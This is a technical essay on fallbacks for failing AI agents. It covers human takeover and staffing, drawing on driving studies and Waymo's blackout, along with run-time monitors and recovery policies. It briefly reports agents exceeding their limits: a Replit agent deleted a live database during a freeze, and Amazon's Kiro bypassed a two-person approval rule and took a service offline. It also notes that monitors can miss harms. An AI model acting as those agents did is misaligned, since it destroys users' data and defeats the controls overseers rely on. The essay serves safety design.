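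Experienced operators who seldom control a plant by hand lose their fine timing and become inexperienced. They overcorrect, the plant's output swings around its target, and it is hard to tell whether the fault or their own actions caused the swings. Yet a takeover usually happens because something unusual is wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation. Operators' knowledge fades too, and people acquire it only by using it. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would lack their skills.

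Operators also need a current picture of the process. Someone running a plant remembers predictions and decisions about what it will do next, rather than raw readings. Building this picture takes time, so manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. An operator who has to act at once can use only minimal information.

Asking the operator to watch the automatic system does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. Companies install automatic systems because they decide faster and take more into account than a person can, so the operator also cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

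### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies of industrial plants and aircraft. Researchers have since measured many takeovers in automated driving, where some cars drive themselves until they reach a limit and then prompt the driver to take control.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated vehicles. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. The review cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Many of these experiments took place in simulators. Data from four car manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers give a shorter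 average of 1.14 seconds.

The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average driver. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the system, then asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Many experiments allow seven seconds. A slow driver would probably hurry to meet that limit, but Liang and colleagues report that tight limits tend to produce fast and poor takeovers.

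A driver's first input also comes well before full control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combines two simulator experiments in which people took over four times per scenario on a city road. Speed and steering settled after eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. The paper also cites studies with worse results. In three experiments, drivers had to say "stable" once they were fully in control, and the average time ranged from 11.5 to 28.7 seconds. In another study, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute out of their lane for over five minutes. In an earlier study by Gruden and colleagues, some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision.

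A warning therefore has to allow time after the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the warning times that various studies recommend, which are mostly 7 to 15 seconds. The remaining buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself. With a much longer warning, a driver who sees no danger may treat the request as a false alarm.

Actual cars may give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane, which is too little time for a human to serve as the fallback. Gruden and colleagues cite two studies that found some takeovers almost impossible to stabilise and recommended that the car stop instead of asking the driver to take over.

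### From driving to office work

Some of these findings should also hold for people who oversee agents. Their attention is elsewhere when the request arrives, and their skills fade if the agent does all the work. A quick response doesn't show that they understand the situation. Clicking "approve" within three seconds is comparable to a driver's first turn of the steering wheel, which comes before the driver has stable control of the car.

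The comparison with drivers understates how much time a human has to take over from an agent. A driver at speed has seconds, but a company can pause most office tasks for hours while somebody reads about what happened. That person can also search a log of the agent's tool calls, whereas a driver who was not watching the road cannot replay the last ten minutes of traffic.

Taking over a car requires less new understanding and skill than taking over an agent's task. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen and already knows how to drive, whereas an engineer's screen won't show that twelve orders are missing from the new database. If an agent has made 600 tool calls in eight hours, reading each for ten seconds takes 100 minutes, before the engineer has checked anything against the databases. Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes is a closer guide than the driving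 studies, though it applied to operators who already knew the plant.

Whether a person can finish the task depends mostly on their skill. The shop's engineer can take over and complete the work if they have migrated databases before, but if the shop used an agent because nobody on its staff could do the migration, a person can at best supervise a shutdown.

### People overseeing agents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly reported incidents in which the interaction between people and an AI agent broke down, and sorts them into 12 types. It separates "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because the user had different options in each. All 12 types occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent worked alone between check-ins, so keeping a person involved throughout does not rule out any of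 them, although it may make some less frequent or less harmful. Like the incidents Perez studied, these cannot show how often people intervene successfully, because they are all failures.

An approval rule achieves little if the agent can ignore it, so, like the restriction to reversible actions, it needs a filter to enforce it. Two of the cases show this. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. In the same year, Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

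Even an enforced approval step protects only if the person examines the request. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without the intended scrutiny. Frequent requests make this more likely. At the 1.6 requests per run in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, someone overseeing 100 runs a day would receive 160 requests, nearly all for legitimate steps.

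A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful, because a careful reviewer of a good agent and a careless reviewer of a bad one may both approve 99% of requests. To measure how careful a reviewer is, a company could insert requests it knows are harmful and count how many the reviewer catches. Bainbridge warns against a similar idea, artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators then stop trusting the system. A company would therefore have to keep such tests rare and tell reviewers that they happen.

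Public data provide little evidence of how well overseers detect errors or how long they need to work out what an agent has done. According to Wang and colleagues, incident reports record the interaction between user and model unevenly, and safety benchmarks test the model with the user's role held fixed.

Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This suggests that having a person available is often necessary for these agents to succeed at long tasks, as well as being a precaution. But an intervention can be a one-line answer or a complete takeover, which require very different amounts of staff time.

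Developers are handing some of the oversight to other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify that oversight. A person who takes over under this arrangement has to reconstruct what the agent did and why the overseeing system let it continue.

### When many agents ask at once

Suppose a company runs a thousand agents, each of which escalates one case to a human every eight hours, and a case takes 12 minutes. The cases add up to

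1,000 × 12 minutes = 200 hours of work,

which keeps 25 people continuously busy for eight hours. With exactly 25 people, any random bunching of requests creates a backlog that nobody has spare time to clear. With 30, the arrangement looks comfortable. If escalations arrive independently and the length of a case varies randomly around 12 minutes, a standard queueing formula gives a 25% chance that a case has to wait, and those that wait do so for 2.4 minutes on average.

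If all thousand agents escalate at once, perhaps because a service they all use has failed, the 30 people need almost seven hours to handle every case. Half an hour after they all start, they have closed 60 cases and are halfway through another 30, while 910 agents are still waiting for someone to look at them.

The 12 minutes may be enough for a person to answer a question, but probably not to take over the task. If each case takes two hours, ordinary demand alone requires 250 people, or one for every four agents.

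On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion.

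Waymo (2026) told its California regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. There were few problems in the first hours, but requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

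The few cars that remained stopped did the most harm. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, workers had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 in the area, so SFCTA was probably counting stops rather than cars.

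Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence supports him. Waiting for an assistant is a reasonable fallback for one car when the answer comes promptly. It failed here because one event caused many cars to request help at once, and the waiting cars were obstacles. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first. Assistants who treat each car as a separate case may not see which to free first. Agents that depend on one another's output could block one another in the same way.

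Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because the power cut had also hit its own facilities. A company whose agents and staff use the same network should expect an outage to make some of its staff unavailable just as the agents' requests for help arrive.

### Holding states and staffing

The most useful remedy is a holding state, the agent's version of a minimal risk condition, in which the work can wait safely until somebody arrives. An agent may get no answer, just as a remotely operated car may lose its connection, so the program must be able to put the task into its holding state by itself. If a request for approval gets no reply, the agent should wait in that state and never treat the lack of a reply as consent.

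How long the holding state lasts determines how many agents a team can cover. If each of N people handles one case in s minutes and all the agents may escalate together, the team can answer everyone within H minutes only if the number of agents is at most

N × (H/s, rounded down).

Thirty people handling 12-minute cases can cover 60 agents if the holding time is half an hour, 600 if it is four hours, and 1,200 if it is eight. Extending the holding time is usually much cheaper than hiring. In the migration, for example, the shop could keep taking orders on the old database until an engineer is at work.

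When holding times differ, the order in which people take cases matters. Suppose 100 of the thousand waiting agents have less than an hour left. If the 30 people take cases at random, they close 150 in the first hour, but only about 15 of those are urgent. If they take the urgent ones first, they finish all 100 in 48 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo has introduced such triage for operational problems. An agent's deadline should come from the task's records where possible, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may also be wrong about how long it can wait.

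When many requests arrive at once, they often have the same cause, and one answer may settle them all. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the context it needs and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic signals that have lost power. However, a shared answer can also spread errors. If an engineer wrongly tells 900 agents that a payment service has recovered, all 900 may act on it.

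### Staged handovers and summaries

A staged handover gives a person time to respond and ends safely if nobody does. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, people reclined during the automated drive, and the system told them whether they could sleep. To hand back control, the car raised the seat, asked the driver to take over and sounded a tone every five seconds, then continuously for the last five seconds. If the driver had not taken over after 30 seconds, the car stopped. For an agent, the stages could last hours. The program would put the task into its holding state, alert a person, let them read everything but change nothing, and transfer control only once they accepted it. If nobody accepted in time, it would alert someone else well before the holding state expired.

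A summary can shorten the reading. Bainbridge's account of what operators remember suggests that it should emphasise what will happen next over what has already happened. For the migration, a person could act within minutes on a summary stating that new orders are going to the new database, that twelve named orders exist only in the old one, that those orders will fail at 3 p.m. on Thursday, and that restoring the backup would erase them.

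But if the agent writes the summary, it passes its mistakes on to the person. An agent that had never noticed the twelve orders would report that all was well. Ordinary code should therefore compile the facts from the databases, the mail service and the scheduler, and the agent should add its plan and reasons, labelled as its own.

A second AI system could also check the work alongside the person, as Radpour (2026) proposes in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI system misses 30%, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 6%. This figure is projected rather than measured, and the benefit shrinks if the two share blind spots, as two versions of a model may. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong AI output. A fluent summary makes such deference more likely. Having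 the person record their own view before reading the AI system's could help keep their errors independent.

### Rules on who must be available

After the San Francisco power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. In the resulting report, his office argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards than one with a human backup on board. Markey has also called for a federal investigation and is working on legislation.

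The ratio of staff to machines is a poor measure of safety on its own, so a rule that only set a minimum ratio would not be enough. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. The example of the thousand agents has more staff per machine, one for every 33, and still fails when all the agents escalate together. A better rule would require the company to show that it can answer every agent within that agent's holding time after a failure that affects them all, and to run fewer agents if it cannot. For companies whose agents do varied work, the rule would also have to specify which staff can take over which tasks.

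Those staff need practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that is impossible. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The shop's engineers could do one migration in ten themselves and take over another halfway through, on a copy of the data. This uses some of the labour the agent was meant to save, and it will be harder to justify to a manager as the agent improves and the fallback goes unused.

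## A second policy that continues the task

A second policy could take over from an agent without waiting for a person. It is the fallback closest to the baseline controller of Simplex, because it keeps choosing actions until the danger has passed. An older or weaker general model can fill this role, but it lacks training in recovering from another model's mistakes. Researchers have also built policies specifically for recovery, and some narrow fields already have programs that engineers trust to take over.

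### Why refusing can cause harm

Most guardrails for language models (programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs) refuse whatever looks unsafe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) argues that refusal is not always safe, because a system already in danger may need to act to escape. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed and a guardrail blocks its next command, the car may crash. Similarly, blocking every tool call after step 3 of the database migration would leave the twelve orders stranded.

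Pandya and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of training guardrails on labelled text or on the immediate result of one action. Such a guardrail may block the final command before a collision but allow an earlier one that made the collision unavoidable. Their method, ReGuard, evaluates an action by its later consequences in the world.

### Measuring the closest approach to failure

The method starts with a failure margin ℓ(s), a number that measures how far state s is from failure and is negative inside the failure set. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a shopping agent, it could be the budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a state is

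V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ].

The minimum is the closest the system ever comes to failure under a given policy. The maximum selects the policy that keeps this closest point as far from failure as possible. Some policy avoids failure forever if and only if V(s) is zero or more.

For the car approaching a wall, let the margin be its distance from the wall, with distance past the wall counted as negative. V is then the distance left after the hardest possible braking. At distance 8, V is 6 at speed 2, 0 at speed 4 and −4.5 at speed 5. The viability kernel is the set of states with V ≥ 0, which here means v² ≤ 2d.

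ReGuard judges a proposed action by estimating Q(s, a), which measures how close the agent comes to failure if it takes action a in state s and the best policy acts from then on. An agent never has access to the full state, so ReGuard estimates this from the text the agent receives. When outcomes are uncertain, the formula averages over them. An action that leads to a value of +10 nine times in ten and −10, a failure, once in ten averages +8 and passes as safe. Simplex would reject this action because the Simplex guarantee has to hold for every possible outcome.

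### Training the monitor and the fallback together

A single network learns Q, which both parts of the guardrail use. The fallback takes the action with the highest Q, and the monitor overrides the agent whenever the agent's action has a Q of zero or less.

During training, the network tries actions in a simulator, which reports the margin after each one. If action a leads to state s′, training moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards

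(1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }, with γ = 0.99.

Because of the minimum, a later failure also lowers the values of earlier actions. If every action available in s′ leads to a crash, their values become negative, and so does the value of the action that led to s′. After many repetitions, the network can detect that a crash is unavoidable several steps before it happens. The (1 − γ) term is there so that the repeated calculation converges.

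The network is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. It scores every possible next word or word fragment, and the training turns these scores into safety estimates. Pandya and colleagues restrict the choice to words that were likely under the original model, since the network might otherwise learn to output gibberish.

One of their experiments shows why the fallback and the monitor should match. They used a different fallback, which reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. They paired it with a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would itself cause a crash. The pair did not do substantially better than the unprotected agent, because the monitor could not detect states from which a crash had become inevitable and so switched to the fallback too late.

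### Three simulated tests

In the first test, a language model steers a car past two round obstacles towards the right-hand side of a track. The car moves at constant speed and cannot brake, so refusing to act is never safe. At each step the model reads a description of the scene and chooses from a short list of steering commands. The table shows how well each policy drove on its own. The reference policy receives the exact position and heading instead of text.

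| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on the reference policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgements of safety | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The same trained guardrail protected three language-model drivers of increasing size, and each reached the goal more often with it than with any other guardrail tested. A guardrail that stopped the simulation when it predicted a crash had the lowest failure rate, but it did not help the drivers reach the goal more often. A real car at speed also cannot stop instantly.

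ReGuard's monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to keep the car safe. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which the fallback failed to do so. The car can therefore leave the fallback's recoverable region without triggering an alarm.

The second test was a simulated shopping site. The agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. The small model used in ReGuard succeeded with five when it lacked ReGuard's training. Eight cases are too few to show which method is better, but the tie suggests that a general model may already be a good recovery policy for a familiar task.

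In the third test, the guardrail could only advise a driver simulated by another language model. When it stepped in only if the driver's intended action looked unsafe, the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. But Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct steering action in its prompt, so this test measured whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find that action itself.

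These results are good evidence that a small model can learn to recover when a simulator measures failure. The fallback remains unverified, and its region is an estimate. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent work still lack reliable simulators, and that each guardrail they trained covers only one fixed definition of failure.

Part of the migration would suit this method. The margin for stranded orders could be the number of hours before the oldest one reaches the three-day limit. A simulation of the shop could calculate that number, and a policy could learn to copy the orders across in time. There is no such margin for false emails, because nothing measures how far a true statement is from being false. A developer could have a language model judge the emails, but in the driving test, policies trained on a language model's judgements reached the goal in 44.4% of runs,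 compared with 81.9% for the same kind of training on correct choices. A stronger judge might narrow that gap, but the developer would need correct answers to check whether it did.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

A monitor might be able to verify each plan a recovery policy proposes, even if nobody can verify the policy itself in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this for machines under computer control. The monitor always stores one plan that it has already found to be permanently safe, meaning that the system will stay out of the failure set while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever, under any disturbance the model allows. A car's plan might be to pull over and stop. Fast aircraft cannot stop, so theirs might be to fly in circles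 that never cross.

At each moment, the system goes through five steps:

1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with that command.
3. The monitor uses a model of the system to predict where the plan leads. If disturbances are possible, it computes all the states that the system could reach.
4. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is not, or if the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the stored plan.
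5. The system executes the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

The proof is again by induction. The first stored plan is permanently safe, only another permanently safe plan can replace it, and what remains of a safe plan after its first command is still safe. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are badly wrong. A baseline controller that plans poorly only reduces performance, because the monitor will override the primary controller more often than necessary.

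Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulations of groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. Their baseline controller used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft at a time. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision. With the run-time check, all 15 crossed the circle and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just above the required 1,500. In a simulation of 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times and every robot still reached its target, so a fallback that takes over for a few steps and then returns control need not end the mission.

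The check needs an accurate model and enough time to run it. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about the next seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, which is probably too short for such a manoeuvre. Without more computing power, a real system would fall back on its stored plan much of the time.

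### Predicting the effects of tool calls

For an AI agent, the plan would be a list of tool calls, and the monitor would have to predict what those calls do. Repeating the last command forever corresponds to making no more calls, so every plan has to end in a state where halting is safe.

Take the migration in which the shop's website and phone app switch databases in separate calls. At the start, the stored plan is to make no more calls, which is safe because the old database is still taking every order. The agent then asks to switch the website to the new database. A second policy proposes this plan:

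1. Switch the website.
2. Switch the app.
3. Copy across every order that the new database lacks.
4. Stop.

The monitor runs the plan on copies of both databases, with simulated orders arriving between the calls. No order is lost or stranded, so the monitor stores the plan and allows the first call. Next, the agent requests deletion of the old database, which still holds the only copies of twelve orders. Any plan that begins with the deletion loses those orders, so the monitor refuses and continues with the stored plan. It switches the app, copies the orders across and stops.

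A monitor whose only fallback was halting had to block the first of these switches. Here the stored plan makes that switch permissible and also completes step 3 of the migration after the agent has gone wrong. The second policy could be a language model, because the check doesn't depend on the policy's competence. This design is more promising for open-ended work than a policy trained for one domain, because nobody would have to write a recovery procedure for each task in advance.

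However, this approach depends on predicting correctly what the stored plan will do. If the call that switches the app fails, perhaps because a service is down, app orders keep going to the old database, so the plan needs another step for that case. Four calls that can each succeed or fail give up to 16 sequences to check, and each further call doubles that maximum. The plan can also stop working after the monitor has approved it, for example if a colleague changes the password it needs.

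Events outside the databases are even harder to model. Mehmood and colleagues consider it acceptable to require an accurate model, since traditional control theory requires one as well. That is reasonable for the movement of an aircraft, but no comparable model exists for what 5,000 customers will do after reading an email. A language model could guess their likely responses, but the safety proof requires a limit on everything they might do. This kind of run-time check could therefore cover work inside databases, files and other software that engineers can copy, but it would have to treat a message to a customer as a step whose consequences it cannot predict. Mehmood and colleagues tested only robots and aircraft, so this extension to agents is untested.

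### Handing control back

Once a second policy has removed the danger, the agent may be able to resume. In the original Simplex designs, a controller that had made an unsafe proposal stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes retraining the primary controller while the fallback runs, then returning control to it automatically. The fallback is verified in advance, as in ordinary Simplex.

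While the fallback runs the system, the primary controller, a neural network, keeps proposing actions that are not executed. A simulator predicts where each action would have led. The network learns from a large penalty for any action that would have taken the system out of the fallback's recoverable region, and from a performance reward for other actions.

In one test, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback braked to a stop, turned to a random safe direction and drove on. At full speed, the fallback took over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and returned control once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances prevented constant switching. In other tests, the monitor simulated the primary controller for the next ten steps and returned control if the controller would not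 trigger another switch in that time. A badly chosen rule for returning control wastes time but does no harm, because the monitor can always switch again.

The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 rounds of retraining. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the fallback before and after the retraining, using the same 1,000 starting points.

| | Reached the target | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time |
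|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| After retraining | 970 | 8 | 22 |
| After 3 million more steps of ordinary training instead | 879 | 78 | 43 |

The retraining probably worked better than further ordinary training because it concentrated on the situations in which the network had been making mistakes.

The actions a controller learns from also matter. In a test with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the network on the replacement. When tested without the fallback, the resulting controller took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. When they instead kept the unrecoverable action as a training example and penalised it, the controller took none. A controller trained only on the replacements may therefore not learn to avoid unrecoverable actions.

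Another test, an artificial pancreas, shows why some fallbacks have to return control. The controller delivers insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. It has no way to counteract an overdose, so its fallback switches the pump off. Phan and colleagues call a state recoverable if, with the pump off, blood sugar never falls too low. That definition doesn't cover high blood sugar, which would develop if the pump stayed off for long.

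Retraining is harder with a language-model agent. A company that rents a model usually cannot change its weights, although the developer could. The training signal is also less reliable. In the rover test, the monitor's rule was exact for the simulated system, so a network that learned not to trigger the rule also learned to be safe. An agent's monitor may miss some kinds of harm, and training the agent not to trigger it could teach the agent to cause those kinds.

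A company could still use the simpler idea of simulating the agent before it resumes, running it on a copy of the shop's data and returning control only if the monitor raises no alarm. But a language model's actions vary from run to run, so ten runs without an alarm would show, with 95% confidence, only that the alarm rate is below about 26%.

### Trusted programs in narrow domains

Some fields already have programs that can check or replace a learned component. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system their company, MSBAI, built for engineering and space operations. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a validated program makes the final decision. That program may simulate air flow, calculate orbits or keep aircraft apart, depending on the task. Grosvenor and colleagues compare this design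 to Simplex, with the learned agents as the primary controller, the rules engine as the switch and the validated program as the verified component.

The comparison fits some of these programs better than others. An algorithm that keeps aircraft apart can choose a manoeuvre itself, so it can take over. A program that calculates airflow can show that a proposed design is wrong but may not be able to supply a better one, in which case it can only serve as part of the monitor.

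GURU's main results measure how well the combined system works. For aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of air-flow simulations that converged (settled on a stable solution) rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 single attempts. This is useful automation, but a simulation that fails to converge mostly wastes computing time, so the figure is little evidence of how well the system would recover from danger. For nuclear reactors, where a takeover would matter most, Grosvenor and colleagues describe several of the combined mechanisms as research targets.

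They argue that the same division of authority can carry over to new fields even if every model, rule and solver changes. But each field then needs its own validated program. For a tax return, this could be software that calculates the tax from the figures entered, although it could not detect income the agent had left out. No comparable program exists for an email to customers.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) suggests a smaller fallback for robots controlled by a language model. A gate permits only actions within a mission that an authorised person has signed, and it refuses everything else, including when the gate itself has an error. That rule alone could leave a robot arm pressing on someone because it has no valid instruction to let go. The paper therefore proposes a short list of pre-authorised emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning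 to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. Each would be allowed only in narrowly defined states.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate but not the emergency actions. Two language models produced 109 unauthorised actions in 240 trials, and the gate rejected all of them. No robot or simulator carried out any action, so the trials give no evidence on whether the emergency actions would bring a robot to safety.

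The idea could still suit software agents, because one short list of fallback actions might serve many tasks on the same systems. For the shop, the list could include making a fresh backup, cancelling scheduled deletions, closing the shop to new orders and calling an engineer. Engineers could write and test these four scripts once, but they would also have to define when each is safe to run. A backup can fill the disk and bring the database down, and closing the shop for a day may cost more than the fault did. The scripts could keep existing orders safe until an engineer arrives, but none of them would finish the migration.

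## Can one fallback be both safe and able to finish the task?

Engineers could test the four emergency scripts thoroughly because each does so little. A second language model might finish the migration, but nobody knows how to verify one. This conflict between verification and competence may be general, and the argument that no fallback escapes it has four premises:

1. Engineers must verify a fallback before they rely on it.
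2. At present, engineers can verify only simple or narrow systems.
3. Finishing an open-ended task takes competence close to the agent's own.
4. No simple or narrow system has that competence.

If all four are true, no fallback that a company can rely on today can finish an open-ended task. This argument concerns task recovery, which the Simplex guarantee does not cover, so it is not an objection to Simplex itself. Zheng and colleagues stress that the verified controller does not have to match the functionality of the primary one.

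The requirement to verify is a design rule that engineers adopt because the Simplex proof depends on it. The other premises are empirical. Better tools could extend what engineers can verify, someone could build a simple system with broad skills, and the competence needed to finish varies by task.

### Verifying something other than the fallback

Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought among engineers. One requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. The other does not assume that the backup controller is safe. Both allow formal guarantees. Black-Box Simplex, in which the monitor checks every recovery plan at run time, belongs to the second school. Engineers therefore do not strictly have to verify the fallback.

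Engineers must still verify the monitor and the model it uses for predictions. For an agent, that model can predict how databases and files will behave, but not customers. A weaker form of the argument therefore holds. Engineers must verify either the fallback or each of its plans, and for many tasks they can do neither.

Run-time checks can also guarantee safety more easily than progress. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial to guarantee, because a monitor can reject every new plan. They prove that the primary controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the baseline controller always finds such a plan, and the monitor always accepts it. In an unfamiliar task, finding a safe plan whenever one exists may take nearly as much competence as doing the task itself.

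### Checking an answer instead of producing it

The claim that engineers can verify only simple or narrow systems has good support. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one simple steering controller for a delivery robot. Its state consisted of two numbers, the distance from the path and the error in heading. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, notes that the computation needed to find safe regions on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. Approximations need less computation but may weaken the guarantee.

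However, checking a result can be much easier than verifying the system that produced it. Sha's sorting example relies on this. The output must contain the same items as the input, in the right order. The untrusted program can move items but not add, change or delete them, so the small verified component only has to check the order by comparing each item with the next. For a million items, this takes 999,999 comparisons. The verified bubble sort that serves as the fallback may need about 500 billion. At 100 million comparisons a second, the check takes a hundredth of a second and the bubble sort up to 83 minutes.

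Bubble sort is therefore a fallback that is both verified and able to finish the task, though slowly. Few of an agent's tasks are like this, because sorting has a complete specification and a badly sorted list does no harm before it is checked. An agent usually changes things as it works, and only some of the results are easy to check. In the migration, a short program can check that every order in the old database is also in the new one, however the agent copied them, but no program can reliably check that an email to 5,000 customers is true.

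A check also does not finish anything. When the untrusted program fails, Sha's system still has bubble sort. A shop without a verified copying script could let several unverified agents attempt the copying, each on its own copy of the data, and accept the first result that passes. If each agent succeeds 80% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

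1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

Similar models tend to share faults, so the real figure would probably be lower. But a bad result never reaches the shop, and completion is likely, though not guaranteed. That may be good enough for work with a check that is complete and easy to run.

### Keeping a way back

A fallback could also just keep the task finishable until a person or a repaired agent takes over, which may require much less competence than finishing it.

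van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering for Liveness*, developed a filter that preserves the ability to return to a chosen set of states. They illustrate the need for it with a drone that moves along a line and can determine its position only in certain stretches, with gaps between them. Its goal is in the third stretch. A filter that never lets the drone leave a stretch would keep it in the first one forever. If the drone only has to get back to some stretch within a time limit T, it can cross the gaps and reach the goal.

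The filter needs a backup controller that can return the system to the chosen set in a known time, T_b. It has two parts:

1. While the primary controller acts, the filter adjusts its commands as little as possible, so that the backup controller, if it started now, would always be back in the set after T_b.
2. A clock measures how long the system has been outside the set. When it reaches T − T_b, the backup controller takes over.

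In a simulated race, a drone had to see one of seven beacons at least every 6 seconds, and the backup controllers needed 2.2 seconds to bring one into view. The primary controller could therefore fly for up to 3.8 seconds without seeing a beacon. The backup took over twice, and the drone still passed through both gates. The proof assumes that engineers know the equations of motion and already have a suitable backup controller. The race was a single example in which the model was exact.

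The same idea would permit the ten-minute software upgrade that a monitor has to block if its only fallback is halting. Suppose the shop may stay closed for 30 minutes and a tested script can reopen it in five. The agent could then work on the closed shop for up to 25 minutes, provided the script works from every half-upgraded state. The equations of motion establish that the drone's fallback works from every intermediate state, but engineers would have to test the shop's script after each step of the upgrade. A step that converts the data to a new format might break the script.

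### Staying able to finish without finishing

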